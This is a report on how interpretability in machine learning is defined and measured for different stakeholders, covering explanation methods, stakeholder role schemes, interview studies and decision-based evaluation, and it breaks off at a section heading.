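# Measuring interpretability by what each stakeholder needs

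## What interpretability is, and why it has no single measure

Interpretability, in machine learning, is how far a given person can understand a model well enough to do what they need to do with it. Interest in it grew as banks, hospitals and courts began to act on predictions from models that nobody could follow step by step. Researchers have since produced a great many methods for explaining models, but they have not settled what the word means. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. (The sorting is approximate: on 25 answers that the researchers checked by hand, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time.)

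In this report, a model is a function that a computer has learned from data. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a model that predicts the selling price of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. It uses eight variables, called input features: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Training the model meant finding a weight for each feature so that the predictions came close to the prices of past sales. Because the model is linear, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The weight on bathrooms is $350,000, so each extra bathroom raises the prediction by that much, regardless of the other features. A neural network for the same job could have millions of weights, and a reader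 would usually learn nothing from looking at any one of them.

### The main kinds of explanation

An explanation is information shown to a person about how a model works or why it gave an output. The most direct kind is the model itself, if it is small enough to read, like the apartment model with its eight weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives another example, a model made of three if-then rules that use a person's age and number of past crimes to predict whether the police will arrest them again after release.

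Feature attribution is the usual choice when the model is too big to read. It gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, that matches those predictions near the original input. The simple model's weights are the scores. SHAP uses a scoring method from game theory. A feature's score is how much the prediction changes when that feature's actual value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could become known. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

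The two methods would give different numbers for the same bathrooms in the apartment model. LIME would roughly recover the weight, $350,000 per bathroom. SHAP would compare the apartment with the average one, so if the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, a two-bathroom apartment would score +$175,000. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who does not know what each one measures could easily misread them.

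Another way to explain a model's output is to show similar examples. A trained network represents each case as a list of numbers, and software can search for the past cases whose lists are closest. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of a tumour that a model classifies as malignant, where the explanation is a set of other tumours that the model represents similarly. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment.

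A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in the input would have changed the output. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) uses the standard example, taken from earlier legal work, of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. Someone can produce this explanation just by trying different inputs, without examining the model's internals.

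The last kind describes what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that they can link to a concept, and for the circuits through which those patterns affect one another. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. The most common topics in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues were concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders (31% of papers), the mechanisms of networks (19%), and feature attribution (18%), with some papers counted under more than one topic. But of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques for it. One reason may be that descriptions of internals are hard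 for outsiders to use. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that a developer can do little with knowing that layers 7 and 9 of a network interact, and that a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs.

### One word for several things

People call a model "interpretable" for different reasons, which Lipton sorted into two groups. Some people mean transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works. Others mean that someone can produce a useful explanation after the fact, though that explanation may not show how the model works.

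Transparency comes in three versions. A model has simulatability if a person could use the input and the weights to work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each part has a plain meaning on its own, as the weight on bathrooms does. The third version, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model settles on a single solution, but they generally cannot prove this for deep networks.

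A model can have one of these and lack the others, which undermines the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. No one can simulate a linear model with ten thousand input features, or a deep enough decision tree. Linear models also often need heavily processed input features to match a network's accuracy, which leaves their individual weights with little meaning, while the network works from raw inputs that a person can recognise. Even the weight on a simple feature can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the input features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

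People accept reasons from human decision makers every day, even though humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. Lipton treats this as both a defence of accepting such reasons and a warning against it, since admissions officers have cited "leadership" and "originality" for choices that concealed racial or gender discrimination. An explanation can be plausible but wrong about what drove the decision. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

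Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency, and it too calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

### A property that nobody can measure directly

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue from this that interpretability is a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change factors such as the number of input features, whether users see the weights, or the screen layout. A researcher can measure outcomes such as how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow it, and how often they catch its errors. Interpretability is whatever connects the design factors to these outcomes, and researchers can learn about it only by changing a factor and measuring the outcomes.

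Which outcomes matter depends on the person. A regulator may need to know why a model led a bank to refuse a particular applicant. A data scientist needs to find a bug in the model, and a manager needs to decide whether to act on its forecast.

Some latent properties have accepted measures. Psychologists infer general intelligence from batteries of tests, and a single score makes sense because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Measures of interpretability don't rise and fall together in this way. In the apartment experiments, showing people the weights of a two-feature model made them better at predicting its output, but people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes. Averaging those two results would hide what a buyer relying on the model needs to know. The latent-property argument therefore supports a stronger claim than its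 wording suggests, which is that "interpretability" may name several properties that a better instrument would not merge into one.

### Where the need comes from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanations are needed when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that the people who built the model could not write everything they cared about into its training goal. Many systems work without explanations, such as software that sorts mail by postal code or steers aircraft away from collisions. People don't ask for reasons when mistakes have minor consequences, or when engineers have tested the system so thoroughly that people trust it.

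They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. They can't do this for a consideration that somebody left out. For example, a clinical system tuned to lower cholesterol may not account for whether patients will keep up the treatment. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to list in advance every way it could be unfair.

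Lipton recounts a case in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it and more of them might have died. The model's score on test data did not reveal this problem, because the test data came from the same hospitals. A doctor who saw the weight the model gave to asthma could spot it at once.

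If people could fully state their goal for a model, they could score the model against it and would have less need for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once those fields had formal criteria. An explanation is most useful when people can't fully state the goal, but then any score for the explanation will also cover only part of what matters. Researchers can partly get around this with a narrower test, such as planting a known fault in a model and counting how many people find it. They then know how well the explanation exposes that sort of fault, but they still have to argue that it would also expose faults nobody thought of.

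### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide the possible tests into three kinds, according to how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task on real data. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, and researchers count the correct diagnoses. For a system that gives students homework hints, researchers measure how well the students do on a later test. The natural baseline is an explanation written by a human expert, since an automatic explanation that helps users less than that has little value. These experiments are slow and expensive, and the experts' time is hard to get.

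Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people, but it simplifies the task so that volunteers can take the place of specialists. In forward simulation, the best-known example, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers can also show people pairs of explanations and ask which is better, or ask how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

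Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for human understanding, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of input features with a non-zero weight, and show that their method scores better on it. This costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is reasonable once earlier experiments with people have shown that the property tracks something useful. To find out which properties do, they proposed filling in a large grid with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Each cell would need its own experiment in a real application, which they admit would be expensive.

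Machine learning researchers mostly use easier tests that don't involve users. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers reported some test of faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The survey did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Of the 34 practitioners, 44.1% said that one of their main difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

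### Whether interpretability is relative to a purpose

If the need varies with the person and the task, interpretability plausibly does too. Buchholz gives the most careful version of this view, a means-end account in which asking for an explanation involves specifying a topic (what to explain), a stakeholder (to whom) and a goal (why). The explanation method is the means, and people ought to use it if and only if it serves the ends they have specified. The claim that a method "produces explanations" therefore cannot be right or wrong until somebody specifies the topic, stakeholder and goal.

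Buchholz insists on specifying the topic and goal of an explanation as well as the stakeholder. A loan applicant might ask both why the bank refused the loan and how the system works inside. These are two topics for one stakeholder, and a counterfactual addresses only the first. A counterfactual about income may help the applicant contest the decision, but it can fail as advice on what to do next, because the model's rule need not match real-world causes. Buchholz concludes that nobody should use counterfactuals for such advice, however clear applicants find them.

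Krishnan goes further in the 2020 article *Against Interpretability* and doubts that the concept is worth keeping. According to Buchholz, Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise definition and obscure people's actual goals, such as safety or freedom from discrimination. On this view, interpretability is at most a means to those goals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes Krishnan's claim that treating it as the problem "artificially constrains the solution space". For example, auditing outcomes across groups might be enough to determine whether a model discriminates, even if nobody understands how the model works.

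Later evidence supports some of Krishnan's critique. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often work better than interpretability methods for steering a language model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Comparing interpretability methods only with each other would not have revealed this. But Orgad and colleagues also give the best reply to Krishnan. Ordinary tests can detect that a model fails but cannot explain why, and knowing why may be the only way to repair a fault or rule out a hidden one. Krishnan is right to demand comparison with other tools, but the critique does not show that those tools will always perform better.

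Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. An explanation can even match the model's predictions while relying on different input features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica reporters approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that does not use it.

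For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read. Rudin argues that with tables of meaningful input features, such a model often loses negligible accuracy, which is the usual objection to using one. The three-rule model of re-arrest is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

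The argument about faithfulness holds for every user, because whether an explanation matches what the model computes does not depend on who is asking. A readable model removes one source of error for all of them. But users differ in how much faithfulness they need. A developer looking for bugs can use an explanation that is right 90% of the time as a source of hunches to check, while a judge deciding one person's bail cannot. Rudin's remedy is also limited because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design.

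A readable model can also mislead an honest reader. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a small proof. Suppose a measurement X₁ equals the quantity of interest Y minus a disturbance X₂ that is statistically unrelated to Y. The best linear model recovers Y exactly by adding X₁ and X₂, so it gives both a weight of 1, even though X₂ has no connection to Y. In medicine, a disease might depend on blood pressure and not on age, but because normal blood pressure rises with age, the best model will give age a weight to correct for that rise. A doctor who concludes from this weight that age matters for the disease would be wrong, despite understanding the model's arithmetic.

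Rudin and Buchholz disagree less about the definition of interpretability than about methods. Rudin writes that interpretability is specific to a domain and that there cannot be an all-purpose definition. Rudin also co-wrote the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which treats explainability as more than a property of the model. *Position* (2026), by contrast, leaves the user out. It calls explainable AI "causality in disguise" and treats reality itself as the target of an explanation, whoever wants to know. That would suit a scientist looking for causes, but a user who needs to know why the model got something wrong needs an account of the model, including how it departs from reality.

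### Attempts at a formal definition

Some researchers have answered the charge of vagueness with mathematics. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, define what they call δ-interpretability, and their picture is a parent judging a teacher. The parent tests the child on some task, lets the teacher give a lesson, and tests the child again. In the definition the child is a "target model" M, which may be a person or a simple piece of software, and the teacher is a procedure that passes on information, often from a more complex model. After the lesson the target model has become M′. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

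e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

where e is the expected error on the chosen task. If an engineer's error rate falls from 20% to 15% after the lesson, δ is 0.75, and values closer to 0 are better. A δ above 1 means that the lesson got through and did harm. M′ must belong to the same class of models as M, so a linear model may come out with better weights but may not turn into a neural network. In one of their cases the target is a semiconductor engineer, who used a list of rules from a more complex model to improve the yield of a manufacturing process.

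This gives a number anyone can check and ties the explanation to something useful. The number still depends on the learner and the task, though the definition specifies exactly how. The definition also counts improvement from any cause. If the procedure told the engineer the best machine settings, the error would fall and Dhurandhar and colleagues would have to count the procedure as interpretable, even though the engineer would understand nothing new. For software, the rule about staying in the same class limits this kind of cheating, but nobody knows how to state that rule for a human.

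*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) repeats the complaint that the field has no agreed definition and offers a general one. The newest attempt, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), starts from forward simulation. An input is translated into terms the user understands, and the user predicts the answer. The model then computes its answer from the original input, and that answer is translated too. If the two answers always match, the user can predict the model. Checking every input is infeasible even for tiny problems, since a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues also consider successful prediction necessary but not enough, because a user could get the outputs right without understanding how the model reaches them. They add three conditions: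 the model should discard information that is irrelevant to the task, its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and its structure should be of a type the user can reason about.

A definition of interpretability can be formal and still depend on the purpose and the user. Haufe and colleagues choose one purpose, finding which input features are related to the outcome, and state a test for it. A feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, common forms of SHAP and counterfactual explanations all fail this test because they give non-zero scores to features like X₂. The same scores may be exactly right for someone who only wants to know which features the model uses in its calculations. The conditions set by Barbiero and colleagues also refer to a given user, and they assume that user's concepts and habits of reasoning are known.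 Before the conditions can be applied to a loan applicant or a radiologist, someone has to find out how that person reasons and with what concepts.

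## Describing who needs an explanation and what for

A researcher testing an explanation has to decide whom to test it on and what those people should be able to do with it. "Loan applicants" is too vague, because the researcher could recruit people whom a bank has just refused or volunteers who imagine a refusal, and the two groups know different things. The researcher also has to decide whether the explanation succeeds if readers can say why the bank refused them, or only if they can find the error in their file. Researchers have proposed several schemes for describing people and their needs more exactly, but disagree about whether a person's job is a good guide to what that person needs.

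### Six roles around a model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by their relation to the system. They describe six roles:

- Creators build the system or own it. They want to improve it on whatever measure they care about, such as accuracy, speed or freedom from bias, so they need to see how it works inside as well as why it gave particular outputs.
- Operators enter the inputs and receive the outputs. They want to be sure that they are asking the system the right question and passing on what the decision maker needs.
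- Executors make decisions with the help of the output. They want those decisions to be good by their own standards, which vary. One driver wants the shortest route and another wants the prettiest.
- Decision subjects are the people whom the decision affects. They want to know the reason for it, often so that they can challenge it or get a different result next time.
- Data subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used for training. They may want to know how their data affects decisions about others, or what would happen if they had it deleted. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a model that compares each new case with stored ones changes at once.
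- Examiners audit or investigate the system. They may need to rerun it as it stood on the day of a disputed decision and try altered inputs, which is costly if the system keeps learning.

One person can hold several roles. A driver with a navigation app is its operator, executor and decision subject. Roles are sometimes hard to assign, and Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is in a hospital, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient agrees to it. People in different roles can also have opposed interests, as when a lender fears that applicants who understand its model will game it.

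### Separating what people know from what they need

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that roles conflate a person's expertise with their needs. People expect a creator to know machine learning and therefore to want debugging tools that work on single input features. But an auditor might want the same detail without having the same training. Doctors and patients can both be executors, yet they need different explanations. Needs also change as someone gets used to a model, even if their role stays the same.

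Other schemes place people on a scale from novice to expert, and Suresh and colleagues find the same fault in them. Novices get teaching tools and experts get debugging tools, as if people's skill determined what they need. A single scale also leaves out what people know from experience. Someone who has never heard of a neural network may know a great deal about how lenders treat people in their neighbourhood.

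Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, had already tried to sort people by goal instead of social role. In their scheme, "affectees" need to know which changes in the input would have changed the output. "Users" need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works. "Engineers" need to know the internal process, because they want to change it. Anyone who wants to understand the inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job. Yet Zhou and Danks tie this need back to expertise by saying that explanations for engineers can assume a high level of technical education. That assumption is true of most people who build models, but not of a refused applicant who wants to know how the bank's system works inside.

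Suresh and colleagues describe who needs an explanation separately from what they need it for. They divide knowledge into three types. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from a person's own experience and values. Each type can occur in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject of the data, such as lending or medicine) and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings). One person can have several of the nine resulting combinations. For example, knowing the mathematics of training is formal knowledge of machine learning. Knowing about redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, is formal knowledge of the milieu.

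They describe needs at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it, which are too broad for anyone to achieve directly. Below these are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- make sure that it complies with standards or regulations
- work out how to use its output in later actions
- justify those actions to someone else
- find out what happens to one's own data
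- learn about the subject the model covers
- contest a decision

The lowest level has five tasks. People may need to judge whether a single prediction is reliable, detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour, find out what information the model uses, find out how different factors influence its output, or learn the model's strengths and limits. A task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for instance, helps an applicant contest a decision and a bank comply with the law.

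Suresh and colleagues suggest comparing similar explanation methods at the level of tasks, because a person can perform a task directly and a researcher can score the result. Describing what stakeholders know also helps researchers recruit participants. If researchers cannot find enough doctors for a study of a diagnostic tool, medical students may be suitable because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. But researchers may learn little about real loan applicants from a study of loan explanations if its participants have no similar experience. These suggestions are sensible, but Suresh and colleagues call the benefit for user studies speculative and did not run such a study.

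They did test whether the scheme could describe existing research by using it to label 58 papers on interpretability, and every category appeared in more than one paper. This is fairly weak support, because they left out papers that did not discuss users, and some needs still did not fit, such as a company's wish to persuade its customers. The counts are more informative: debugging a model and justifying a decision each appeared in 21 papers, while contesting a decision appeared in 7 and finding out what happens to one's data in 6. Only 4 papers considered people with formal knowledge of the milieu, such as ethicists.

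### One loan model, four people

Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income, debts, payment history and postcode to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. The table describes four people in both schemes. The roles follow Tomsett and colleagues' loan scenario, and the other columns apply Suresh and colleagues' categories. Another analyst might fill in some cells differently.

| Person | Role | Main knowledge | Objective | Task to test |
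| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Creator | Formal and instrumental, in machine learning | Improve the model | Find the kinds of applicant for whom it predicts badly |
| Loan officer | Operator, and also executor if the officer has the final say | Instrumental, in lending | Decide how much weight to give the score, and justify the decision | Judge whether one score is reliable |
| Applicant | Decision subject | Personal, in the milieu and about their own finances | Contest the refusal, or get a loan next time | Detect a mistake, or find out which factors counted |
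| Auditor | Examiner | Formal, in lending and its regulation | Ensure compliance | Detect discriminatory behaviour |

The two schemes agree on much of this but would lead a researcher to run different tests. Tomsett and colleagues say that creators, such as developers, and examiners, such as auditors, both need explanations of outputs and a view of the system's workings. Under the other scheme, a developer and an auditor may share a task, such as checking whether postcode stands in for race, but need the result in different terms. The developer can work from the model's components, while the auditor may need the same finding stated as approval rates for legally protected groups.

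People in different roles can also have partly the same need, as a loan officer and an applicant do. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed the head of AI at a bank, who said that the bank's representatives want to grant more loans and so look for explanations that show how to turn a refusal into an approval. The applicant wants the same thing. A designer working from roles might build two explanations when one, worded differently for each reader, might be enough.

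The schemes also differ on who can improve the model. In the role scheme, creators aim to improve it and examiners make some suggestions, so a researcher would have little reason to ask applicants to look for errors. Yet an applicant may know of an error that no developer knows about, such as a debt still listed in their file years after they paid it off. Suresh and colleagues treat debugging as an objective that anyone may have.

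Finally, Tomsett and colleagues disagree with Suresh and colleagues about what makes an explanation good enough. An applicant might learn that an income $3,000 higher would have secured the loan. For Tomsett and colleagues, this gives decision subjects one of the things they want, knowledge of how to get a better score. Suresh and colleagues object that such an explanation leaves it to applicants to change themselves. If redlining shaped the data, they would rather alert the applicant to possible discrimination, since that is stronger evidence for challenging the decision. The choice between these explanations is partly a judgement about whose interests they should serve, and an applicant who needs the money this month might well prefer the income figure.

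Roles are still a quick way to find overlooked people, such as the past borrowers whose records trained the bank's model and who are missing from the table above. They also help in deciding who may see what, since an explanation that shows the loan officer similar past cases may reveal other customers' finances. A researcher could reasonably use roles to list the people involved, then describe each person's knowledge and needs before recruiting anyone.

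### What interviews found

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations to learn what people need from explanations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The most common readers of explanations were machine learning engineers, who used them mainly to check a model before release, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the model's decisions.

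Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Five served engineers and three served staff such as loan officers, but none served an applicant, a patient or a customer. The organisations compared explanation methods for loan officers by "completeness", meaning that the feature scores add up as SHAP scores do. This criterion tests only the explanation's arithmetic, so a method could pass without helping any loan officer make better decisions.

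The organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often conflicted with what experts knew about the subject, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Some took too long to compute when a customer was waiting, and some could leak private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea of why they wanted an explanation. Suresh and colleagues also blame research habits, since a method designed without a specific user in mind tends to be clearest to the people who build it. Such a method may be excellent for debugging, but it takes a further test to show that it also helps a loan officer or an applicant.

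Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers are the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for problems in the model before and after release. Much of the work of interpretability was conversation among these groups. One interviewee said, "Interpretability is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". Builders complained of a "curse of knowledge", meaning they could not tell what their colleagues did not know. A data scientist in healthcare described doctors who always look at the same five things and had no use for a ranking of 200 features. Settling on features the doctors could act on took several discussions.

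These interviews suggest that the usual experiment, in which one person reads one written explanation alone, misses how explanations are passed on. A refused applicant will often hear the reason from a bank employee, who chooses what to include and how to put it. However, 17 of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, so most of what Hong and colleagues report about consumers is second-hand.

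Large language models have added more kinds of stakeholder, because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it to customers. For *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people at 10 private organisations, including lawyers, product managers and designers. Interviewees most often asked about the design decisions behind the model (53%) and the reasons for an output (47%). Fewer wanted a basic explanation of what a language model is (24%), its limits (22%) or how the company handles customer data (20%). Only 2% mentioned the model's confidence in each output.

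Participants' requests varied with their jobs. Developers and quality assessors wanted technical details that would help them choose a model or find faults in it, while product managers and designers thought about what to disclose to customers or ethics boards. All the end users wanted to know who had made the model, but only 2% of participants mentioned this, so the study included at most one or two end users and gives almost no evidence about them.

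Balayn and colleagues also found that several people who deployed these systems did not know what harm the systems might cause, and so could not ask for information about it. Many of the items that earlier researchers had considered important never came up in the interviews. Balayn and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot set disclosure duties just by asking stakeholders what they want. The same caution applies to researchers choosing what to measure, because stated needs will leave out whatever stakeholders don't know to ask about.

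The differences between groups can also be overstated. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, point out that many published tables matching groups to kinds of explanation are speculation. They interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, 16 of whom had held more than one role, and concluded that different groups need different kinds of explanation only to a limited extent. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees wanted, among other things, access to engineers they trusted and information about how the system fails, and some needed to be able to explain the system to someone else. All 18 had postgraduate degrees, though, so these interviews can't show how far a developer's needs differ from those of a typical loan applicant.

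### What developers and non-developers study

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, studied what people do rather than what they say they want. They collected 14,676 papers on interpreting models that process text, and had a language model pick out the 2,009 relevant ones and label each by field and method. When one author checked 100 papers by hand, more than 90% of the labels were correct. They then compared papers from natural language processing, the field that builds these models, with papers from fields that use them, such as medicine, neuroscience and the social sciences.

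Work on a model's internal components was about five times as common inside natural language processing as outside it. Researchers in other fields preferred methods that relate inputs to outputs. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not use large language models, 17.5% of those from outside the field and 6.3% of those from inside it used LIME, SHAP or similar methods. Among papers that did use large language models, 48.7% of those from outside and 30.8% of those from inside used explanations in ordinary language. Researchers can get these explanations by asking the model for them, but they are often unfaithful.

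The outside fields also differed from one another. In healthcare, 66.5% of papers explained individual predictions, which makes sense because doctors treat one patient at a time. In neuroscience, 75% explained the model's general behaviour, because the scientists wanted to compare it with brain activity.

Calderon and Reichart take this as evidence that non-developers care less about a model's internals. The data fit that reading, but convenience and familiarity could also explain them. LIME and SHAP come with convenient software, and Calderon and Reichart say that many researchers choose them because they are familiar. If tools for studying internals were as easy to use, the figures might look different. The comparison also uses a research field as a stand-in for a stakeholder, but the author of a medical paper is a scientist, who may want something different from a nurse or a patient.

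### "End user" as a catch-all

Many studies describe their audience only as "end users" or "laypeople", which can hide very different needs. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, divides the people interested in explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. In its example of an insurance company that uses AI to price policies, the "users" include the employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the clients who apply for cover. No single test could cover all three, because the employee needs to know whether to trust one quote, the director needs to know whether the tool prices risk well in general, and the client may want to dispute the price. The six-role scheme, by several of the same researchers, had separated these people into operators, executors and decision subjects.

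Preece and colleagues add that users, unlike developers, theorists and ethicists, generally do not write the research on explanations. Research teams therefore usually have no user who could object when a study of "end users" recruits whoever is easiest to find.

### Rewriting one explanation for each audience

A designer who has described several audiences can then give each its own explanation of the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents an IBM toolkit with eight explanation methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. In its loan example, the loan officer sees similar applicants whom the bank approved, a refused applicant sees which factors to change, and an executive sees a simpler model that approximates the whole system. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later paper on the toolkit, describes an online demonstration with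 separate explanations for a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer.

These pairings are plausible, but they are the designers' own judgement, and Hoffman and colleagues class them as speculative. The toolkit's two built-in measures, faithfulness and monotonicity, require no human participants, so they could not be used to detect that an applicant would have learned more from the officer's explanation.

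Language models have made this kind of tailoring much easier. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built XstrAI, a system that turns one set of SHAP scores into separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists, and applied it to models that predict diabetes and stroke. The prediction and its scores go into a fixed record used for every audience. One language model plans the text for each audience, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back up to twice. In one stroke case, the checker flagged a draft for patients that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the prediction toward negative.

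Most of the evaluation used other language models as judges. Three judges correctly matched every text to its intended audience, compared with the third they would have got right by guessing. They also ranked the texts against those of 11 simpler set-ups. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients. For data scientists it came third, behind two set-ups that named the audience in a single prompt. The judges agreed well about the texts for patients and data scientists but poorly about those for clinicians, so XstrAI's first place for clinicians is weaker evidence.

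Musicco and colleagues tested the texts on people only in a small survey, in which fifteen people, five for each audience, read six texts written for their own group and rated them from 1 to 5. The clinicians and data scientists had at least three years' experience in their professions. The "patients" were laypeople without medical or technical backgrounds, and Musicco and colleagues do not report that any of them had diabetes or a raised risk of stroke. Participants did not have to make a decision or answer a question about the model. They also saw no texts from a competing system or written for another group, so the survey cannot show that tailoring helped.

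Clinicians rated the texts 4.3 for usefulness and 4.1 for trust, while laypeople rated them 3.5 and 3.0. The patient texts were also less faithful to the evidence. A language model could almost always identify from the clinician and data scientist texts whether a feature had raised or lowered the prediction, but it succeeded only about 70% of the time with the patient texts. The patient texts depart from the evidence partly on purpose, leaving out the numbers and moving features that a patient could change, such as body mass index, further up the list. A reader might take that order as medical advice, although a SHAP score describes only how the model used the feature. The survey would not have caught this misreading, because laypeople only rated whether they had understood the factors behind the prediction (4.2 on average), and someone who had understood them backwards could have given the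 same rating.

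## Stating the need as a decision and estimating how much an explanation could help

When readers rate an explanation as clear or useful, their ratings do not show whether they can do anything better after reading it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose writing the reader's need down as a decision and valuing the explanation by how much it improves that decision. (They presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.)

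With δ-interpretability, Dhurandhar and colleagues also measured improvement on a task, but they did not estimate how much improvement was possible. If an engineer's error rate barely changes, the explanation may be poor, or the engineer may already have been doing as well as anyone could. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the best score that anyone could reach with the available information. Researchers can make this estimate before showing anyone an explanation.

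### Writing a need as a decision task

A decision task has four parts:

- the actions *a* that the person can choose from
- the states *s*, which are the possible facts that the person does not yet know, exactly one of them true
- the payoff *u(a, s)*, a number that scores each action in each state
- the prior *p(s)*, which is how likely each state is before the person learns anything about the case

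Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, because nobody then learns whether the patient was ill. The doctor can see the patient's data X, the model's prediction Ŷ and an explanation Z. The researcher needs past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often each kind of patient is ill.

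Other needs fit the same form. A developer debugging a model chooses among revised versions without knowing the right answers for future cases, and the payoff is accuracy on those cases. For a refused loan applicant, Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* suggests using the decision of whether to put effort into changing the application. The unknown state would then be whether the bank would accept the changed application, and the payoff would weigh the loan against the effort. An applicant who suspects a mistake in their file instead decides whether to contest the refusal, and an explanation that is valuable for one of these decisions could be worthless for the other.

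### The best possible score

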